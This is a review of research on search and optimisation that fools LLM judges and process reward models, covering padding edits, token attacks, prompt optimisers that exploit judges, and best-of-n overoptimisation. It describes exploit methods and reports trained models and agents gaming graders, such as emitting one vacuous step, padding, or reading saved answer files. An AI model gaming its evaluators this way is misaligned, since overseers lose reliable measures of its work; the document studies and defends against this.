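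Lucky winners would help explain the low success rates on other judges, because a score that was high by chance on one judge gives no advantage on another. In the transfer chart, each judge's success rate on its own winners is 100 per cent only because those answers had already succeeded against it. If each judge had scored its own winners a second time, some would have failed, and the drop in success rate on other judges might look smaller.

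## Does the same kind of search work against reward models?

BITE's results are hard to interpret because nobody checked whether its edited answers were better than the originals. The MAP-Elites search that Shihab and Afrin ran against process reward models avoids this problem because it counts a rise in score only when the edit also makes a correct answer wrong. They call that rise the exploit gain. If an edit raises a solution's score from 0.60 to 0.75 and makes its correct answer wrong, the exploit gain is 0.15. If the answer stays correct or the score doesn't rise, the gain is zero.

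### Five kinds of edit

The program chooses from five kinds of edit:

- Confident conclusion: it replaces the final answer with a plausible wrong one and adds a confident ending that nothing in the solution supports.
- Verification padding: it surrounds the wrong answer with fluent steps that claim to check or restate the work but add no evidence.
- Authoritative wrapper: it puts the wrong answer in formal mathematical language.
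- Nearby overwrite: it changes the final number slightly and leaves the rest of the working alone.
- Repeated assertion: it states the wrong answer several times.

Each kind of edit comes in five sizes, giving the grid 25 cells. For each solution, the program first tries one edit of each kind and then runs 40 rounds. In each round, it picks an occupied cell, switches to another kind of edit or moves one size up or down, and applies the new edit to the original solution. Unlike in BITE, edits never build on one another.

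The solutions came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Before scoring an edit, the program compares the final answers of the original and edited solutions with the known answer. An edit that leaves no readable answer doesn't count. Of the 120 original solutions, 107 passed the check. The check covers only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the added sentences made sense.

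### A few large gains and many tiny ones

The main target was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which gives each step a probability of being correct. Shihab and Afrin turned these probabilities into a single score in two ways, by taking their mean and by taking their minimum. They repeated the search on harder competition problems from a set called MATH-500, and on a second reward model from the RLHFlow project:

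| Reward model and problems | Exploits, mean scoring | Exploits, minimum scoring | Largest gain, mean scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 44 | 1 | 0.294 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 41 | 19 | 0.232 |
| RLHFlow, GSM8K | 645 | 675 | 0.005 |

The exploit count includes any rise in score, however small, so it is a poor guide to how badly a model fails. RLHFlow had about 15 times as many exploits as Qwen on the same problems, but its largest gain would only raise a score from 0.600 to 0.605. With minimum scoring on MATH-500, 19 exploits remained, and the largest gain was 0.020.

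Even for Qwen under mean scoring, the search finds some wrong high scores but fails on most problems, and the largest gain is not typical. The 44 exploits came from 4,815 scored edits and from about 18 of the 107 problems. Only four problems had a gain above 0.1, and three of those had a gain above 0.2.

Shihab and Afrin excluded a third model, made by Skywork, because the software had failed to read its scores and returned zero for every solution. This error made the model appear to have no exploits.

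The rounds of selection gave no measurable benefit on this small grid. Each search could score 45 edits per problem, enough to try all 25 cells. Exhaustive search and random edits each found exploits in 12 cells. MAP-Elites, which keeps varied candidates, found them in 10, while a search that kept only the single best edit found them in three. On a later measure, the average best gain per problem, exhaustive search reached 0.024, random edits 0.022, MAP-Elites 0.021 and the single-best search 0.009.

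### Why padding raises a mean

Most of the successful edits against Qwen were verification padding, and simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose a solution has k steps with a mean score of r, and an edit appends m steps with a mean score of u. The original scores add up to kr and the new ones to mu, so the new mean is

(kr + mu) / (k + m)

Subtracting the old mean, r, gives the change:

m(u − r) / (k + m)

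The mean rises whenever the added steps score higher on average than the existing ones. With four original steps at 0.6 and four added steps at 0.9, the change is 4 × 0.3 / 8 = 0.15, so the score rises from 0.60 to 0.75. Twelve added steps would raise it to 0.825. Padding cannot raise it above 0.9, the mean of the added steps.

The wrong answer lowers the score a little, and the padding must offset that. If the fourth step contains the wrong answer and its score drops from 0.6 to 0.2, the mean of the four steps falls to 0.50. Adding four steps at 0.9 raises it to 0.70, which is above the original 0.60.

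Minimum scoring uses the lowest step score, so appending steps can never raise the result. In the example, the minimum falls from 0.6 to 0.2. An edit could still raise the minimum by rewriting or deleting the lowest-scoring step.

Padding also depends on the reward model underrating correct work, because it works by diluting low scores. If the model gave every step of the correct original a score of 1, nothing could score higher. This dependence may be one reason the search failed on most of these easy problems.

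The padding doesn't have to sound convincing. In a control experiment, Shihab and Afrin replaced the five kinds of edit with plainer ones. Each added 2 to the final number and made one other change: inserting empty filler, restating the goal, altering an earlier number, dropping a step, or swapping the numbers in a calculation. The search found 47 exploits, all from the two kinds that added padding, either filler or a restated goal.

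*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, shows that the formula also predicts when padding fails. The team added redundant steps to solutions without changing their answers. Qwen's score rose by more than 10 per cent for 47.6 per cent of the solutions. Math-Shepherd, another process reward model, showed a rise that large for 22.4 per cent, and its average score fell slightly because it rated the added steps below the existing ones.

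They also prompted Llama 3 8B, a general language model, to judge the same solutions. Its scores correlated with correctness at 0.340. Padding lowered that correlation by 0.010, while it lowered Qwen's by 0.089, from 0.434. A judge that reads the whole solution may be less sensitive to padding than an average of step scores, but this test used fixed edits and didn't search for the judge's own weaknesses.

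### Does taking the minimum solve the problem?

Minimum scoring blocks padding, but other searches can get around it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models in two ways. They first used gradients to find up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. On a small Skywork model, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the average for eight solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. Skywork's scores estimate the probability of success, so an average of 0.95 for flawed solutions is a confident error.

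That Skywork score comes from the last step alone. *VersaPRM* (2025) lists this scoring rule alongside the mean and the minimum. Last-step scoring is even easier to exploit by appending text than the mean, because the earlier steps' scores aren't averaged in.

The token search failed against Qwen with minimum scoring, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that using the minimum kept the score from rising. But a larger Skywork model used the last step instead, and its score still rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. The model may therefore matter as much as the scoring rule, and eight solutions are too few to separate their effects.

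In the second test, they trained a small language model to earn high scores, so the search changed the model that writes the solutions instead of editing one solution. With Skywork's scores as the reward, the reward passed 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. With Qwen's minimum step score as the reward, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, then stop. That sentence contains nothing false, so it gets a high score, and because it is the only step, its score is also the minimum.

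Models trained against averaged scores can learn to pad their output on their own. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the average step score made up 40 per cent of the reward, and models learned to break simple operations into many small steps. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026), a model trained on medical questions pushed its mean score close to 1.0 while its accuracy fell 0.9 points below the untrained model's. When training used the minimum score instead, accuracy stayed above the untrained model's. Using the minimum can therefore help, if something else stops the model from saying nothing.

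### Repairing the reward model

Shihab and Afrin also used the exploits to retrain Qwen. In their most careful experiment, they divided the 107 problems into 53 for repair and 54 for testing. A search on the repair problems found 20 exploits, all of them verification padding. For each one, they trained the model to reduce a penalty:

penalty = score of the wrong version − score of the correct one + 0.10

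The penalty is zero when the wrong version scores at least 0.10 below the correct one, and positive otherwise. For example, if the wrong version scores 0.75 and the correct one 0.60, the penalty is 0.25. A second term kept the scores of ordinary correct solutions close to their old values, so the model couldn't reduce the penalty just by lowering every score.

They then ran new searches on the 54 test problems, before and after repair. The search found exploits on eight problems with the original model and on two to four with the repaired ones, depending on the random seed. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. Repair helped on problems the model had not seen, but the worst exploit was still more than half as severe as before.

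A simpler repair, without the second term, had more impressive results. A new search found one exploit instead of 44, and none instead of 41 on MATH-500. But these counts are not a before-and-after comparison on the same test problems, so the experiment with 54 test problems is better evidence.

Repair had mixed effects on ordinary scoring. The probability that the model ranked a correct solution above a corrupted one rose from 0.884 to between 0.915 and 0.935. However, its scores became less accurate at indicating whether an individual solution was correct, because repair inflated them for both correct and corrupted solutions.

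The variety of exploits in the archive did not improve the repair. Training on exploits from random search, exhaustive search or only the strongest edits left two vulnerable problems out of 54, the same as the best result with the archive. Training only on ordinary correct solutions changed nothing. Because all the repair examples were padding, the experiment doesn't show whether the repaired model would resist other kinds of edit. A test with new wording was also inconclusive, because that wording fooled the original model on only about 4 per cent of problems. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) instead trains an attacker alongside the reward model, so the examples keep changing.

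### Why covering most cells is not enough

Shihab and Afrin prove that a repair can fix 96 per cent of the cells and still leave the worst-case danger unchanged. Suppose that each of the 25 cells contains an exploit with a gain of 0.30, and a repair removes every exploit from 24 of them. The average gain falls from 0.30 to 0.012, but the worst gain is still 0.30, so a search that reaches the remaining cell does as well as it did before the repair.

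They illustrated this with an artificial grid of 576 cells, giving each cell a known worst gain between 0 and 1. After MAP-Elites had found some of the cells, they set the gains in those cells almost to zero and looked at the worst one left:

| Cells covered | Worst remaining gain |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.954 |
| 82% | 0.954 |
| 96% | 0.616 |
| 99.8% | 0.149 |

Raising coverage from 55 to 82 per cent did not change the worst case. The real situation is harder, because each cell in the grid of edits represents a huge number of possible wordings. Finding and repairing one exploit in a cell gives little information about the other wordings in it.

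A guarantee about the worst case needs to account for how far untested edits can be from tested ones. Shihab and Afrin prove that

worst remaining gain ≤ ε + L × r

where ε is the largest gain left among the tested edits, L is the most that the gain can change per unit of distance between edits, and r is the greatest distance from any possible edit to the nearest tested one. They tried the formula on the Qwen results, assuming that repair would reduce ε to 0.02. With the top 20 of the 25 cells tested, L was 0.46 and r was 1, so the bound was 0.48. That is useless, because the largest gain found before any repair was only 0.294.

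With all 25 cells tested, r drops to zero and the bound to 0.02, but this bound is not a real guarantee. It accounts for distance between cells and ignores differences in wording within each one. L is also only the largest observed rate of change, so the true value could be higher.

### Scoring every possible one-token answer

A search can check every possible input if the inputs are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma, including pieces of words, emoji and fragments of computer code. This produced a complete ranking of the tokens without the generations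 or parent selection used in a genetic search.

A form of "love", usually in capitals, ranked first for eight of the ten models, and "LIFE" and "freedom" ranked first for the other two. These are sensible answers to a question with no correct answer, so their high scores don't make them fooling inputs. Some lower-ranked results are odder. The smallest Gemma model scored "LOVE" at 4.56 and "sonder" at 4.22. "Sonder" is a rare word, coined in 2012, for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. One Llama model ranked an end-of-text marker second, and its top 20 included several fragments of code. The marker and the code don't answer the question, so they count as fooling inputs. The researchers found them without building on earlier high-scoring inputs.

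More common words also tended to score higher on eight of the ten models, and on five of those this was still true after allowing for how positive the words were. A high score for a common word may therefore reflect its frequency as well as the preferences the developers wanted the model to learn.

The reward models' token rankings differed considerably. Even for two models from the same developer, the lowest-ranked tokens were slurs and words about violence in one and mostly code in the other. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, which the researchers suspect is a side effect of training the models to avoid harmful text.

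Christian and colleagues then had the models rank more than 7,000 items from a website where volunteers choose which of two things they rank higher. The average rank correlation between two models, measured with Kendall's tau, was 0.55. Ignoring ties, this means two models put about 78 per cent of pairs in the same order. Between a model and the volunteers, the average was 0.29, or about 65 per cent of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The volunteers are not a representative sample and saw pictures of the items, so their ranking is only a rough measure of true quality. But the disagreement between models doesn't depend on the volunteers, and it suggests that searches against different reward models may find different winners.

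Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers, so the researchers used a version of GCG, the gradient-based search, for anything longer. On the smallest Gemma model, one of the top-scoring answers was again "LOVE", now with the asterisks that mark bold type. It scored 9.05, about 4.5 points more than the word alone. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that large means people would prefer the version with asterisks about 99 per cent of the time, which seems implausible when both answers consist of the same word.

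## Do prompt optimisers exploit a judge when nobody asks them to?

The searches described so far were mostly meant to find text that a judge or reward model overrates. Developers also run searches against judges to improve a system, using the judge's score to measure whether it works better. If these searches also produce unearned scores, a judge can be fooled even when nobody intends it.

Prompt optimisation is a search of this kind. A language model usually follows standing instructions, called a prompt, such as "Read this contract clause and explain any breach of policy." An optimiser runs the model on some example tasks and scores the outputs. It then shows the prompt and the failures to a second model, which proposes a revision. The optimiser scores the revised prompt the same way and keeps the better version.

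BITE edited the answer the judge would read, whereas a prompt optimiser edits the model's instructions and the judge sees only the resulting answers. A revised prompt has to raise scores across many tasks to be selected, so any exploit it contains will affect every answer the model writes.

### How GEPA revises a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a current method. As Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe it, each round goes like this:

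1. Pick a prompt from the pool.
2. Run it on a small batch of tasks, and collect the scores, the model's reasoning and any written feedback from the evaluator.
3. Have a language model read all of this, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If the average score has risen, add the prompt to the pool and score it on a larger, fixed set of tasks.

GEPA can also merge two prompts, which is a form of crossover. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the fixed set.

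In step 1, the program finds the top-scoring prompts for each task in the fixed set and is more likely to pick those that lead on more tasks. If prompt A leads on six tasks and prompt B on two, A is three times as likely to be picked. As in MAP-Elites, a candidate with a mediocre average can survive because it does something unusual well.

The written feedback gives GEPA an advantage over a plain hill climber, whose only feedback is whether the score rose. A comment such as "the explanation does not name the type of breach" can help the optimiser correct a real fault, but it can also reveal which words the evaluator looks for.

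Many of the revisions are real improvements. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's prompts for algebra and science questions gained domain knowledge and warnings about common mistakes, and roughly doubled in length. A long, detailed prompt is therefore not a sign of exploitation. Developers also use GEPA on judges themselves. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) used it and four other methods to revise a judge's prompt, selecting versions that brought the judge's scores closer to human ratings of customer conversations.

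### A pass rate that rose on vocabulary

In most prompt optimisation with a judge, nobody checks the judge's verdicts during the run. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what went wrong over several months of such optimisation on contract review, compliance review and code assessment. Wahi used a purpose-built optimiser instead of GEPA, but the loop was similar. One model diagnosed the failures, another drafted a revision, a third graded the draft, and a program applied and tested it.

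In the compliance tests, an agent read a contract clause and got separate scores for deciding whether the clause broke the rules, quoting the offending words, and explaining the problem. A program could check the first two against a human reviewer's record. An LLM judge decided whether the explanation matched the reviewer's.

One revision added an instruction for the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms that the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but according to Wahi, the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. Nobody had told the optimiser about the judge's preference, but the diagnosing model saw the failed cases with their verdicts, which may have been enough to reveal it.

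This is the clearest case in the study of a judge being fooled by accident, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the judge had also been failing good explanations. In one case, the agent and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target didn't belong in a services agreement but explained why differently, and the judge failed the agent for omitting a standard phrase. Some of the 57-point rise could therefore come from sound explanations that the judge had previously failed. If 60 per cent of the explanations had been sound all along (an invented figure), a pass rate of 80 per cent would be 20 points too high. Precision in finding defects doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it doesn't measure the quality of the explanations.

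The two percentages also can't both come from the same set of cases in a single compliance suite. With 100 cases or fewer, a rate of 23.1 per cent requires a number of cases divisible by 13, and 80.0 per cent requires one divisible by 5, so a set that produced both would need 65 cases. The largest compliance suite had 19. Wahi may have pooled several suites, or the judge may have scored different cases before and after the revision. If the cases differed, that could explain part of the rise.

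### Errors outside the judge

Wahi also describes a loop that revised the judge's own prompt to bring its ratings of code, on a scale of 1 to 5, closer to reference scores. One revision replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose that the scoring program could not read, so the program silently entered a 3 for every rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the loop selected the broken prompt as the best one.

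A constant score can have a lower average error than a judge that is too generous. If the reference scores for four pieces of code are 2, 3, 4 and 2, and the judge gives 4, 4, 5 and 3, the judge's average error is 1.25 points. Scoring every piece 3, without reading the code, gives an average error of 0.75.

No learned evaluator was fooled here. The judge was the thing under revision, and the program around it produced the false improvement. The distinction matters for several of the incidents:

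| Incident | Reported result | Source of the wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations stuffed with favoured terms | Pass rate up from 23.1% to 80.0% | LLM judge |
| Rubric deleted | Average error down from 0.96 to 0.92 | Default value in the scoring program |
| Tax rules deleted from an agent's prompt | Better agreement with the labels | Labels reversed by a data error |
| Agents read saved answers | 100%, against 68.1% without file access | Answers left in the workspace |
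| Judge's prompt tuned on 15 code directories | 80% agreement on those, 51.9% on all 54 | Too few examples |

In the tax case, a faulty import had labelled a non-compliant agreement as compliant. The agent correctly pointed out the missing tax clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked this as an error. The optimiser then removed the rules that had led to the right answer. The agents that read saved answers found the files while working on the task, without an optimiser.

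Only the first row shows a search fooling a learned evaluator. The other rows show that an optimiser can gain from a fault anywhere in the scoring process, as program searches do when they exploit their scoring code. This is a serious practical problem, but a better judge would not have prevented it.

The judges in the study made errors even without any search. One gave a software package 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1 because it never released the memory it used. An optimiser could presumably exploit such leniency, but Wahi doesn't report one doing so.

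### What the safeguards caught

Wahi's main remedy is to stop treating an LLM's approval as final. A program first rejects any proposed revision that makes too many edits, adds more than one example, tells the agent to open files or run commands, or changes the required output format. No model can overrule these checks. If a revision passes them and the grading model then approves it, the program reruns the tasks and undoes the revision if the pass rate has dropped.

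Over about 50 rounds, the automatic checks logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six were for revisions that the grading model had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. Three were for telling the agent to use tools it should not have had, and two were for adding too many examples. One was for the deleted rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught the deletion. The last was for an agent that passed an impossible test.

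Most of these catches are not evidence of exploitation. The six reversals were ordinary bad revisions, since an exploit would have raised the score. The two catches for too many examples happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples per round, while the check allowed one. None of the 13 catches was the vocabulary case.

The impossible test was originally a mistake in a suite of 47 cases. It required the agent to flag the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no sensible analysis would do, so agents that scored 47 out of 47 had to be getting the answer from somewhere else. Wahi now recommends planting such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an audit. If an LLM judge grades the planted case, the case might also expose a judge that passes anything with the right vocabulary.

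Wahi also holds out some cases from the optimiser, which can reveal a prompt that overfits its training cases. This would probably not have revealed the vocabulary exploit, because the same judge grades the held-out explanations and presumably gives higher scores for the same terms. That exploit was exposed by a separate measure of whether the agent found the defects.

The held-out sets are too small to provide much evidence. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases (nine cases) and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones (two cases). Wahi reports that rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by up to one case, so a gain of two is weak evidence. The other held-out sets had only four to eight cases.

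Four rounds of changes to the judge's rubric did not help either. Exact agreement with the reference scores stayed between 42.6 and 46.3 per cent, no better than the original 46.3. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 25 of the 54 code directories to 28, or 51.9 per cent. For 39 of the directories, the reference scores came from another model that Wahi had tuned to match human scores.

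The study is one author's field report on internal systems that outsiders cannot inspect. All the models came from one family, most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each result comes from a single run. Wahi did not compare the same optimiser with and without the safeguards, so it is unclear how much the safeguards prevented. Because the incidents came up during other work, the study can't show how often optimisers exploit a judge.

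### Loopholes left open on purpose

Researchers can study the question in a more controlled way by leaving a loophole in the scoring and seeing whether an optimiser finds it. Biddulph and Carroll did this with GEPA in three settings, which Biddulph describes in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. In one, a model builds chains of linked words and must criticise its own work. An LLM grader reads the criticism along with the chain, so admitting a weak link can lower the score. The optimiser can raise the score by telling the model to insist that every link is sound.

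GEPA usually wrote such strategies into its prompts in plain English. Deleting the offending instructions generally reduced the exploitation and improved true performance, though in a few cases leftover phrases still encouraged exploitation indirectly. A developer who reads the winning prompt therefore has a fair chance of spotting the problem, but a smaller one if the model was exploiting the grader before the search began. In an early version of the word game, the model often skipped the self-criticism without being told to, so the prompt did not need an instruction to skip it.

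These experiments show what GEPA does when a loophole exists. The researchers built the loopholes in, so the results don't indicate how common such loopholes are in ordinary judges.

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) looked for shortcuts in a test they had not designed to contain any. They took 148 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length, and had two optimisers rewrite each prompt until GPT-4o met the requirements more often. A common shortcut was to tighten the requirement, for example by asking for exactly 65 sentences when the original prompt asked for at least 50.

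An LLM judge flagged rewritten prompts of this sort in 85.8 per cent of cases for one optimiser, TextGrad, and 37.2 per cent for the other, PrefPO. It also flagged 12.8 per cent of the original prompts, which no optimiser had touched. If that is the judge's false alarm rate, and it misses nothing, the share of prompts with real shortcuts is

(flagged share − 0.128) / (1 − 0.128)

or about 84 per cent for TextGrad and 28 per cent for PrefPO. The false alarm rate on rewritten prompts may be different, and no person checked the flags.

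An answer with 65 sentences has at least 50, so the program was right to pass it. Singhal and colleagues object that such changes restrict the answer needlessly and lower its quality in ways the test doesn't measure. Their concern is reasonable, but the changes are closer to teaching to the test than to fooling a judge. A program also made the final selection in this experiment, so a judge's errors had little chance of deciding the winner.

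### Essays that improved only in their judge's eyes

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment in which scores diverged from quality in a simpler loop. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The experiment used two copies of the same language model to revise 23 college application essays. One copy judged each essay, giving a score from 1 to 10 and written advice, and the other then revised it. They repeated this five times.

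Pan and colleagues ran every essay under four settings, which varied whether each copy of the model received one or three earlier rounds of the conversation. This produced 92 series of revisions for each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three human readers graded each essay with the same rubric, and no reader saw two versions from the same series. Another copy of the model graded the essays one at a time, without the conversation.

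With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop gave the original essays about the same scores as the human readers, but scored the revised ones much higher. In the final round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still higher than the human ones, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

The copy that graded the GPT-3.5 essays without the conversation gave scores close to the human ones, so the revised essays did not fool GPT-3.5 in general. The inflation depended on the conversation history and on how much of it the two copies shared. The gap between judge and human scores was clear when both copies saw the same number of earlier rounds, but was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric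 in the same way.

In one sample run, the judge's five rubric scores averaged 5.8 for the original essay, 7.6 for the first revision and 8.6 for the second, which mostly reworded sentences and added two at the end. When the author then returned the essay unchanged, the average fell to 8.0 and the score for details dropped from 9 to 7, so at least some of the movement in that run was noise.

This loop had no selection, because the author always continued from the latest version, even if an earlier one had scored higher. The experiment shows that repeated feedback can inflate a judge's scores, but it doesn't test whether selection over generations does. The result still supports an easy precaution, which is to have a fresh copy of the judge score the final version without the history.

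GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, and the milder result with GPT-4 makes it hard to guess how a current model would behave. Two newer studies found related problems when they trained a model's weights on a judge's verdicts, an approach that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) considers alongside selection and prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that its evaluator accepted. Including known answers for 1 per cent of the training prompts prevented the collapse. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model learned to get high scores from a small Qwen judge by writing overlong, repetitive replies, which worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus.

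### What accidental exploits add to the evidence

The deliberate attacks started with a good deal of human knowledge about judges. BITE had a list of eight edits that its designers expected to work, and the null model's reply imitated the judge's form. Wahi's optimiser had no such list, but it also found a change of wording that raised the score. This makes it less likely that judges fail only against people who already know their weaknesses. However, it is one incident, and the true size of the gain is unknown.

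The accidental exploits also look different. The preamble full of compliance terms reads like ordinary office writing, and the exploits in GEPA's prompts were mostly plain instructions. These examples don't support the idea that selection tends towards strange inputs, at least when a language model writes the revisions and the search runs for a few rounds.

Unintended exploits are also more worrying than deliberate attacks because they are easier to miss. An attacker knows that a high score may be false and has a reason to check it, but a developer who optimises a prompt expects the score to rise. A jump from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent then looks like success unless something other than the judge also measures the work.

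## Are generations needed, or would many independent samples do?

Most of the searches that fooled a judge or reward model built each round on the highest-scoring inputs from earlier rounds. Few of the studies compared this with the same number of calls used for independent attempts, and even BITE's random-edit control kept its highest-scoring edits. If independent sampling finds the same fooling inputs in the same number of calls, generations add nothing, and anyone who uses a judge to pick the best of many answers risks picking one that fools the judge.

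### How far can sampling move a model's answers?

Selection makes some answers more likely than they were under the base model, which is the model that writes them. Researchers usually measure this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(probability with selection / probability without selection)

The average is over the answers that selection returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a divergence of one nat means that selection has made a typical returned answer about 2.7 times as likely.

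For best-of-n sampling, the divergence has a simple limit:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, rank all possible answers by score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Without selection, every position is equally likely. An answer wins only if the other n − 1 samples rank below it, so selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). An answer at the top becomes n times as likely, which gives the log n term. Most winners are a little below the top, and averaging over their positions subtracts (n − 1)/n.

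For n = 1,000, the limit is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats, so a typical winner is at most about 370 times as likely as before. The number of samples needed to raise the limit grows quickly, and even a million samples raise it only to 12.8 nats.

This formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved. Many papers had treated it as exact. In the paper's simplest example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the scorer prefers 1. Selection can at most double the probability of a 1, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn. The formula is close to exact when the same answer rarely turns up twice, as with long pieces of text.

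Best-of-n also can't make any particular answer more than n times as likely. If one answer in 1,000 contains an exploit that the judge always ranks first, 1,000 samples will include it 63 per cent of the time, but only 0.1 per cent of the time if one answer in a million does. Sampling is therefore enough for common exploits, and generations could matter only for rare ones that a search can reach in steps.

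### The same thousand evaluations in twenty generations

Suppose a search instead splits its 1,000 evaluations across 20 generations. In each generation, it makes 50 edits to the current answer, scores them and passes the best to the next. The limit for one generation is log 50 − 49/50, or 2.93 nats, and the limits for all 20 add up to 58.6 nats.

Beirami and colleagues prove an additive bound of this kind for a model that writes in blocks, where a program samples several versions of each block and keeps the best before continuing. The total divergence is at most the expected number of blocks times the bound for one block. The same reasoning works for a chain of edits, because the probability of a chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

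However, the two limits measure divergence from different starting points. The 5.9 nats are relative to fresh answers from the base model. The 58.6 nats are relative to the same chain of mutations without selection, in which the program makes one random edit per generation and always keeps it. In the twenty-feature example, every edit adds a feature and none removes one, so the chain without selection would reach the same answer and the divergence would be zero.

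The 58.6 nats are an upper limit, and a real search may fall far short of it. If the model writes each new answer from scratch instead of editing the current one, the final answer is the best of the last 50, with a limit of 2.9 nats, which is less than best-of-1,000 allows. Real edits keep part of the old answer, but a later edit can still undo an earlier one. Different chains can also end in the same text, so the final texts may differ much less than the chains that produced them. If the model repeats itself so much that each generation offers only ten equally likely edits, choosing among them can contribute at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, per generation.

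A large divergence doesn't imply a wrong score either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. Such a model still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on its scores does no harm, however far the selection goes. Conversely, a small divergence is enough to do harm if an exploit is already common. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) similarly criticises earlier theory for analysing the trade-off between reward and divergence without guaranteeing true performance when the reward model is wrong.

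### Sampling alone can lower true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

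The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly it reverses. Both depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, or about 150 samples. The gold score is 1.00 at the peak, 0.95 at 1,000 samples and 0.66 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, then used it to successfully predict the results at 60,000.

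Random noise alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score on average, though by less than the proxy score. The proxies must have systematically overrated some kinds of answer. Larger proxies did so less, with β falling smoothly as their size increased.

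This is good evidence that wrong high scores don't require generations. The main weakness is that the gold standard was itself a reward model, so the experiment could not detect errors that the gold model shared with its proxies. A lesser weakness is that the language models were from the GPT-3 series.

Reinforcement learning, which builds each step on the last, used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in the scores. Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use KL to compare how hard different methods optimise, which is a reason to be cautious about the 5.9 and 58.6 nats. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak gold score.

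*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) later found the same pattern on GSM8K word problems, where accuracy rose and then fell as a reward model chose from more samples. These problems have known answers, so the result doesn't depend on a gold model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that false alarms affected best-of-n more than the attacks that improved a prompt step by step.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern as inevitable, but its theorem shows only that average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. Quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on where the reward model's errors are.

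They illustrate this with 60,000 responses to one prompt. Their artificial proxy agreed with true quality except among its highest-scoring responses, which it ranked in reverse. With the top 5 per cent reversed, at about 50 samples best-of-n began to do noticeably worse than a gentler rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring response. This is because 50 samples have a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^50) of including at least one response from the top 5 per cent, and best-of-n then picks from that group. Khalaf and colleagues also saw true quality rise and then fall with trained reward models, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

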